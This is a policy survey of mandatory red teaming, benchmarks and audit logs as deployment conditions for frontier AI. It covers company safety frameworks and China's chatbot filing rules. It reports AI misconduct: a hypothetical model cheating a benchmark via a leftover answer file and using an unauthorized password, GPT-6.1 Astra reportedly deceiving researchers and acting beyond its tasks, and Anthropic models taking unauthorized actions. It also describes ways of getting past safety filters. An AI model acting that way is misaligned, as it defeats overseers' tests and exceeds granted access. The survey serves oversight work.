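# Mandatory red teaming, benchmarks and audit logs as conditions for deploying advanced AI systems

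## Red teaming, benchmarks, audit logs and the legal checkpoint

Some laws and proposals would let a company train, use or release a powerful AI system only after it produces certain evidence about the system. The main forms of evidence are the findings of people who try to break the system (red teaming), its scores on fixed sets of tasks (benchmarks), and time-stamped records of what it did (audit logs). Most of these rules cover frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. The rules vary greatly in strictness. A government may only ask a developer to publish its test results, or it may forbid a launch until an official has approved it.

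### The three instruments

In red teaming, people or programs act as attackers and look for ways to misuse a system or make it fail. This can reveal failures that nobody had thought to list. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe two discoveries by outside testers. Testers who spoke with GPT-4o, a model that can answer aloud, found that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. Testers of the image generator DALL-E found a family of "visual synonyms" that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before deploying the system. Ahmad and colleagues consider human testers most valuable when an ability is so new that nobody yet knows what a good benchmark would measure.

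President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* of October 2023 gave an early official US definition of AI red teaming, describing it broadly as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" (Federal Register, 2023). Under the order, such testing would often take place in controlled conditions and with the developer's help. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025 (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026). In computer security, the term had usually had the narrower meaning of imitating a real attacker. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI hacking in the White House's executive order* pointed out that the order's wording did not strictly require an attack. If testing becomes mandatory, a company could satisfy such a broad definition by walking ordinary testers through a checklist.

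A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. FrontierMath, for example, is a set of very hard mathematics problems. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In mid-September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162.

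Such scores are less reliable than they look. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43 percent of the problems in its three lower tiers and 40 percent in the top one, and Epoch AI now rescales the old scores to account for them. On the lower tiers, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored about 57 percent, so a law that set its danger threshold at 60 percent would never have flagged any model. A sound benchmark can also mislead. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, examined code that AI agents had written for a popular software benchmark and reported in its *Notes* that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the benchmark's tests.

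In a comment to the US standards institute NIST, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, recommended that evaluators use red teaming and benchmarks together. Red teaming shows that a capability exists, but not how often it would appear in ordinary use. Benchmarks estimate how likely a behaviour is over a range of inputs. Apollo Research wanted evaluators to use both partly because developers can game a benchmark, and partly because models soon reach the top scores, after which the benchmark can no longer be used to compare them.

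An audit log is a time-stamped record of what a system did, which lets others reconstruct and check it later. Coding agents produce something close to this as they work. In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR analysed 5,305 transcripts of METR staff's sessions with the coding agent Claude Code to see whether such records could help estimate how much more productive the agent made people. An investigator can return to a log with a question that nobody had in mind when the work took place, which is impossible with a test score alone. METR was reading its own staff's records, but a regulator reading a company's log also needs some assurance that the company has not edited it or left things out.

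### Five choices in every rule

A rule that makes red teaming, benchmarks or audit logs a condition of deployment must specify which systems it covers (the trigger), when the developer must submit evidence (the checkpoint), what the developer must produce (the evidence), who judges it (the examiner) and what happens if the result is bad (the consequence).

The checkpoint may come before training, before internal deployment (use of the model inside the company that built it) or before public release. An early checkpoint can catch a danger that arises inside the company, but it gives the examiner less to test, since there is no model to attack before training.

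Lawmakers can set evidence requirements through a broad principle or a precise rule. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure with a duty to test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. The named protocol gives developers certainty and is easier to enforce, but it goes out of date and encourages box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and adding rules as regulators gain expertise. It openly assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Anyone who doubts that has reason to want more rules from the start.

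Someone has to decide which version of the model the testers get, and Ahmad and colleagues describe the trade-off. Testing an early version without safeguards helps developers learn what the model is capable of, but that version differs from the product people will use. Testing the released product gives the most accurate picture, but the results come too late to prevent the release.

The developer, a private firm or a government body may do the testing. Apollo Research argued for independent testers who keep their methods secret from the developer, since a company that knows the test may, even unconsciously, build its model to pass. It cited the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning, because investigators of the crashes found that much of the safety assurance had in effect passed to Boeing itself. Apollo Research sells this kind of testing and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument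 is still sound. Outside testers also need permission. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for independent evaluation, because companies' terms of service often prohibited it.

Consequences form a ladder, from weakest to strongest:

1. The developer publishes its test results.
2. It reports them to the government, including details too sensitive to print.
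3. It gives government testers access to the model, so that they can run tests of their own.
4. The model has to meet a set mark before release.
5. An official has to approve the release.

Requirements to publish results, report them or grant access leave the release decision with the developer, which may release a model even after an alarming result. A mandatory test threshold removes that freedom for whatever the test covers. Requiring approval goes further, because an official can refuse on grounds that no test anticipated, and the developer must wait for an answer. Approval also demands the most of the government, which needs staff who can tell a sound test from a weak one.

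### What brings a model under the rule

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, sorts triggers by what they measure: the developer, the cost of building the model, the model itself, or its impact on the public. The working group also considered when each quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. Four common triggers differ considerably on these criteria.

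| Trigger | When the developer knows | What an outsider can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Data-centre operators can check the amount | Tracks danger only loosely |
| Capability score | After training | Anyone with access can rerun the test | Comes too late for duties about training; depends on the quality of the test |
| Revenue | At any time | Company accounts | Small firms can build powerful models |
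| Intended use | When the developer states a purpose | The stated purpose, but actual use only after release | A general-purpose model has no single purpose |

The working group's default advice was to choose a trigger that matches the rule's aim. A rule meant to spare start-ups can use revenue or head count, and a rule against misuse can use scores on tests of the dangerous ability, as developers' own safety frameworks already do. The group warned against using the usual measures of company size as a general trigger, because they miss small developers of powerful models and include large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. It also concluded from an earlier New York rule on AI that many companies may take no action if each alone decides whether a law covers it.

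Lawmakers can combine triggers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) raises the possibility of setting one threshold for general capability and others for particular risks, where meeting any one would be enough. That would cover a narrow system, such as one that is dangerous in biology but unremarkable at everything else.

### Why lawmakers count compute, and what it misses

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The 2023 US order set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the EU AI Act uses 10^25, a tenth of that. No other trigger offers as many practical advantages so early. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute, that developers can estimate it before they build anything, and that the companies running the data centres may be able to verify it.

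Compute's link to danger is much weaker. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute to train than its predecessor, yet it beat that model at many useful tasks, including coding and search. The improvement came from the later stage of training, in which a model learns to reason through problems. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, $200 million of initial training plus $2 million of the older kind of later training buys about the same performance as $20 million plus $2 million with the newer techniques. A compute threshold between those two totals would cover the first model but not the second, even though they perform about equally well. Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be an exception, with compute growing again in the next generation. It also noted that the compute count can be ambiguous. If a large model writes the training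 data for a small one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute belongs in the small one's total.

A developer can also use computing power after training, by letting a model think for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing threshold regime it compared counts training compute and that none imposes duties based on this later use. It says a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in one design may take only 10^24 in another that makes up the difference with compute at the time of use. The second model would be at a tenth of the EU's threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, typically needs less than 1 percent of the original compute. It also quotes the researcher Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely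 to fail to mitigate risk".

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold stay harmless. Techniques for spreading one training run over many small sites threaten the first condition, and better training methods weaken the second. Compute is still useful, and the California working group concluded that it may serve best as an easy first filter to pick out models for closer study, with other evidence used to judge whether they are dangerous. That seems right, as long as lawmakers remember that such a filter misses some dangerous models.

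Developers have recently discussed pretraining loss as another yardstick. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes this measure as a basis for shared safety standards. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each lab would commit under this plan not to cross an agreed limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

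Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal but objected that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. According to his figures, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 on a general capability scale against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Labs could also adjust their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that Anthropic also worries that labs held at such a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

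Any fixed threshold also goes out of date, and lately this happens quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) shows that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At the newer rate, loss falls more in two months than it previously did in a year.

### One model's path through the checkpoint

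Suppose a company plans a model called Heron (the company, model, law and numbers are all invented). Training will take 3 × 10^26 operations. The law's first threshold is 10^26, so the company must notify the regulator before it starts. After training, the company runs a hacking benchmark of 200 tasks, and Heron solves 124 of them, or 62 percent. That is above the law's danger threshold of 50 percent, so the company must bring in an outside red team.

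The testers get three weeks and two versions of the model. Without safeguards, Heron writes working break-in code on request. With safeguards, it refuses direct requests, but testers get the code in 6 of 50 attempts by splitting the request into small, innocent-looking steps. This proves that the weakness exists, but not that 12 percent of real attackers would succeed, since they will not make the same 50 attempts.

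The examiner then learns from the logs that Heron had found the answers to 9 of the benchmark tasks in a file someone had left on the test machine. Without the points from those tasks, the score drops to 115 of 200, or 57.5 percent, which is still above the passing threshold. The logs from internal use also record a session in which Heron got into a company server with a password that nobody had given it for the job. No test had covered this kind of behavior.

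The regulator might now allow the release if the company repairs both faults and the red team's next fifty attempts all fail, although fifty failures in a row are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate of almost 6 percent. It might instead limit the release to security firms whose identity the company has checked, or refuse it because the repair did not work or the logs have gaps. A refusal would mostly delay the spread of these abilities. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that frontier abilities tend to reach open models, which anyone can run on a personal computer, in less than a year.

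### Where voluntary and compulsory rules part

Under a voluntary scheme, Heron's tests could run in the same way and produce the same findings. But the company could also keep the red team out, hand over only the version with safeguards, hold back the logs, or release Heron without fixing the weakness, and it would face no legal penalty for breaking the scheme. Prabhakar and colleagues observe that voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than a binding law does and still be ignored without penalty.

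In autumn 2026 Anthropic voluntarily let METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions, so readers know they are taking much of the case on trust. A law could instead entitle a regulator to see the material and act on it, even if it stayed hidden from the public.

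Whether a rule is mandatory is separate from how strict it is, however. A law can require a company to publish its results and demand nothing more. A scheme can also be strict in one part and optional in another. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes a US order under which the government uses classified benchmarks of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered", but developers choose whether to hand those models over before release. A company can also commit itself to a pass mark that no law requires, though it keeps the power to change it.

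## Company safety frameworks: a high test score as the trigger for safeguards

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a set of rules the company writes for itself on testing its models and deciding whether to train, use or release them. The company names dangerous abilities and sets a level of each, called a capability threshold, at which it commits to having certain safeguards. A high score on tests of these abilities means extra work and possibly delay for the developer.

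### The thresholds in force in late 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the simplest design. It tracks three abilities: helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement (using models to speed up AI research). It aims to prevent severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each ability has a High and a Critical threshold. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, while a model at Critical needs them during development, so the Critical threshold can delay training as well as release.

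Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without added protection. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, an internal body must approve a written safety case before Google DeepMind can deploy a model broadly. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

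Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and the company's website still listed it as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds.

| Danger | A model crosses the threshold when | What Anthropic plans to have in place |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | It can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Filters that block dangerous exchanges, access controls, red teaming, rewards for outsiders who get past the safeguards, and security against theft |
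| New chemical and biological weapons | A well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit | Protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of use |
| Sabotage by the model itself | People rely on it heavily, it has wide access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier | Published accounts of the model's abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the remaining risk |
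| Automated research | It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | Central logs of all critical development work, tests of the model's conduct, stronger red teaming and outside review of risk reports |

Anthropic defines a doubling of the pace as two years' worth of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled if developers achieve that gain in one year.

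None of the four thresholds is a test score. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed one, and asks for a strong argument about risk instead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes that argument for Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed "Model 2". It defends eight claims about misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. One is that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. The report also lists reasons the argument might fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Benchmarks and red teaming still supply much of the evidence, but people have to judge how much risk it indicates.

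The companies also disagree about what to measure. OpenAI's policy has a threshold for hacking, but Anthropic's does not. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 revision stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after that revision. An ability that triggers one company's safeguards may therefore not be covered by another company's framework.

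### The promise to stop

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a much stricter condition. The company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

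Anthropic dropped that commitment when it completely rewrote its framework on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide standard alone. Its reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

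Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations, both involving a model past the automated-research threshold. First, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that strong argument, it must delay until its own protections are as good. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In the most likely case, a close race against competitors whose safeguards are doubtful or unknown, the policy allows Anthropic to continue. Anthropic may also pause, as an April 2026 amendment made explicit, but it doesn't have to.

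Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company might achieve little, but a promise to stop only if everyone else is careful gives no company a reason to stop first. The collective action argument therefore supports rules that bind every developer at once. Anthropic draws this conclusion itself, writing that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and which arguments are good enough.

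### Astra, from test result to release

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest recent case of a threshold affecting a company's plans. In early August 2026, internal tests of the unreleased model showed large advances in coding and hacking. After consulting experts as well, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

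OpenAI applied safeguards to Astra without having shown that the model was over the threshold, because it had been unable to rule that out. This is sensible, because tests of a new model tend to miss some of what it can do.

OpenAI promised more testing and security before any release and, as its framework required, slower development until the right safeguards existed. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks. OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. SmarterX's company blog attributes the pause to the evidence about Astra and a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI said Astra was not involved in the incident. Its chief executive,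 Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if it felt capabilities were outstripping safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its announcement. By then it had confirmed the Critical rating, the first it had given any model for hacking. The release began with a limited set of organisations, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that this was to give businesses time to address vulnerabilities. In its safety overview, OpenAI lists the protections it had added inside the company:

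- stricter isolation of the model and encryption of its saved copies
- monitoring of everything the model does in a task, including its written reasoning
- an evaluation of the model's conduct that can block internal use

Fortune (2026) reported that new monitoring tools would also alert safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and would automatically pause the model if nobody resolved the alert in that time.

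So the framework did work as a condition, because a test result slowed development and safeguards came before release. But OpenAI could still release a model rated Critical once it decided that the safeguards were good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique of the 2025 revision, had already argued that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the document was not much of a commitment. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the published account of the model's tests, to caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

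### Decisions that no threshold required

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which relied on a *Wall Street Journal* report.

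These were problems with the model's behavior, whereas the thresholds in OpenAI's framework are based on capability. An honest and obedient model with the same skills would have received the same ratings. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is good evidence that it will give up a launch over a bad test result, but the standard the model failed to meet was not one of the framework's capability thresholds.

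Anthropic similarly restricted the release of its model Claude Mythos, and Semafor compares OpenAI's phased launch of Astra to that decision. Regulators had scrutinized Mythos's capabilities, and the Pentagon affirmed its ban on using Mythos the day Astra came out. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for hacking, so the company has discretion over whether to limit a model solely because of its hacking ability.

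In mid-August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. On 1 September, Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that the company had paused some training. The incidents that led to the pause involved models that testers had deliberately run without their normal hacking safeguards. In one case, an outside firm's misconfigured test environment had given the model internet access.

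On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. He wanted time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the delay may grow if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable, which amounts to a checkpoint before one kind of internal deployment.

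Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one caused the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may have contributed. Eleven days earlier, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. But neither Nolan nor Lotz connects that activation to the delay, and Amodei presented the delay as a choice.

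Of these decisions, only OpenAI's slowing of Astra clearly followed from a published threshold. The others suggest that the companies are willing to pause even when their written rules don't require it, at least for a few weeks. But an outsider could not have predicted most of these pauses from the frameworks, and cannot rely on the companies to pause again.

### Who decides, and who can overrule them

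At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from management. They need explicit approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the same risk.

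OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the latest version of that company's framework, welcomes the improved security standard but finds the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement.

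None of the three frameworks lets an outsider block a release. Anthropic must have a risk report reviewed externally if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the report's conclusions. The trust can also request a review at any time. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete text and can publish their disagreements.

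The timing of the reports also limits their use as a condition for deployment. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with each new model. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those already analysed. If it concludes that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier models, it has 30 days to publish. Staff could therefore use such a model for weeks before anyone outside the company reads about it.

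### Thresholds that are hard to measure

A threshold can work as a condition only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It chose to write a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, so that less would depend on that determination.

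The company has since revised the definition twice. Since July, a steady overall rate of progress does not cross the threshold, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, and that a steady trend is likely to stay steady. That is defensible, but AI could now do most of the research at a leading company without triggering the safeguards through this threshold. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

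Safeguards can be easier to measure than the dangers they guard against. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal red-teaming method that would find at least as many serious ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company compared an automated system with the bounties it ran from April to September and declared the goal met on 6 October. Anthropic assessed its own work, but it used the outsiders' results as the standard.

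Anthropic also reported in October 2024 that it had missed some requirements in the first year of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The second lapse is more serious, because a test that understates a model's ability can leave the model just below a threshold it should have crossed. Anthropic judged that the risk had been minimal. The next version of the policy doubled the permitted interval between tests from three months to six. It also replaced a fixed safety margin, which one set of tests had not been designed to establish, with a looser requirement.

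Anthropic had respectable reasons for these changes. It had found that the short interval led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet calculate the margin with confidence. It also deserves credit for reporting its own failures, and it now commissions a yearly outside check on whether it follows its procedures. But the company broke a rule, decided how much that mattered and then relaxed the rule. A framework is a weak condition for deployment if the company that wrote it can rewrite it, even if that company is sincere. Anthropic's board must approve changes and the company must publish them, so the main restraint on weakening the framework is public embarrassment.

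Critics doubt that this is enough. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, and more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the first day of trading, Nolan reports. Amodei replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company at the frontier can raise standards elsewhere. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he writes, rival companies soon take an interest in it. The frameworks give him some support. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with such policies, eight of which include conditions for halting development. It lists Anthropic among the eight, although that description fits Anthropic's old policy better than its present one.

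### Why laws build on frameworks

GovAI notes that company frameworks became a foundation for California's and New York's laws on frontier AI and for the EU AI Act. Several of these laws require a developer to write and follow a framework but let the developer choose the capability thresholds.

In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Between February and July 2026 it rewrote its automated-research threshold and then amended it twice. A legislature could not keep up with such frequent changes, which supports the advice of Schuett and colleagues to start with broad principles. Developers also know the most about their own models.

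Under a legal duty to follow the framework, a regulator can act when a company ignores its own rules, which is not possible under a purely voluntary scheme. The duty does less to prevent weak rules. If the law accepts whatever thresholds the developer picks, a cautious company that sets strict thresholds takes on more legal risk than a careless one that sets vague thresholds, so the cautious company has a reason to promise less.

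Developers have begun to separate their legal duties from their wider promises. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match the Californian and European rules. Its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that exceed or differ from its own policy. If regulators enforce only the documents written for them, the most ambitious promises will remain voluntary.

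## China: a test with pass marks before a public launch

The Chinese government requires a company to test a chatbot on at least 1,000 questions, show that at least 90 percent of the answers are acceptable, and file with the internet regulator before opening it to the public. No other country's rules in this survey come as close to making a fixed score a condition of deployment. But the test is mostly about content, especially political content. It does not measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon or would act against its developer's wishes.

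### From the regulation to the launch

The binding part of the regime is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Seven government bodies issued the Measures jointly, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A Chinese company could therefore use a very powerful model internally for months without being subject to the Measures. The regime has no equivalent of the internal safeguards that OpenAI put around Astra.

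Article 17 of the Measures requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities, regardless of how much compute was used in training. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's overview of Chinese AI rules, traces both duties to a March 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which covers news feeds and short-video apps.

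The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice listing recent filings, describes two routes. A service with its own model files with the national regulator. An app that only calls a model somebody else has already filed needs a simpler registration with the local cyberspace office. For a company with its own model, the path looks like this:

1. The company filters its training data, writes banks of test questions and tests the model on them.
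2. It writes an assessment report and attaches the evidence.
3. It submits the filing through its local cyberspace office.
4. Officials put questions of their own to the model.
5. Once the national regulator has completed the filing, the company launches the service and displays the model's name and filing number.

Practice is stricter than the text of Article 17, which sets no pass mark and does not itself require filing before launch. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that most generative models need the regulator's approval before release. A *Financial Times* report, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, described a mandatory review in which officials put long batches of questions to models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI. Many of the questions were about politically sensitive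 subjects and President Xi Jinping. So a Chinese developer must reach a set mark and can be refused approval by an official, which are the two strictest consequences on the ladder described earlier.

If a provider breaks the Measures and no other law fixes the penalty, regulators can warn it, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. For services offered from abroad, the regulator can ask other agencies to take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking those services.

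### The standard behind the assessment

The pass marks come from technical standards. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the first full version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), in February of that year. TC260 asked providers to assess themselves against it when they filed, and to submit the report. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China followed with a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which has been in force since 1 November 2025.

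The "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended, so missing a pass mark is not in itself an offence. But the standard exists to support filing, so a company that wants its filing accepted has every reason to meet the marks. The 2024 document let a company report that it did not conform to a provision, then either prove that another measure had the same effect or set out a plan to comply. The 2025 standard simply rates each item as compliant or non-compliant. It puts the 90 percent requirement in its main text but the sampling method and the refusal marks in an appendix "for reference". It is hard to tell from outside how much weight officials give that distinction.

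The numbers in the test barely changed between the two versions. Other parts did:

- The 2024 document required three samples of answers, which the company checked by hand, by keyword and with a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories). The 2025 standard merges the two automated checks into one.
- Providers must now check their models regularly for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off.
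- The old rule suspended users after three improper inputs in a row or five in a day. Companies now choose the number themselves and announce it.
- The new version omits a requirement to build only on foundation models that somebody has filed, and another to assess the supply chain for chips.

### The questions and the marks

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two, grossly inaccurate content and content too unreliable to help the user, apply to services with higher safety needs, such as medical information.

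The 2025 standard gives these minimum sizes and marks:

| What the company tests | Question bank | Sample | Mark | Worst result that passes on the smallest sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, checked by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable | 100 unacceptable answers |
| Answers, checked by software | The same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable | 100 unacceptable answers |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
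| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |
| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | 160 unacceptable items |
| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable | 2% of the sample |

The main bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 questions, and the company decides how to distribute the remaining 870. It must update the banks at least once a month and reassess the model after an important update to the model.

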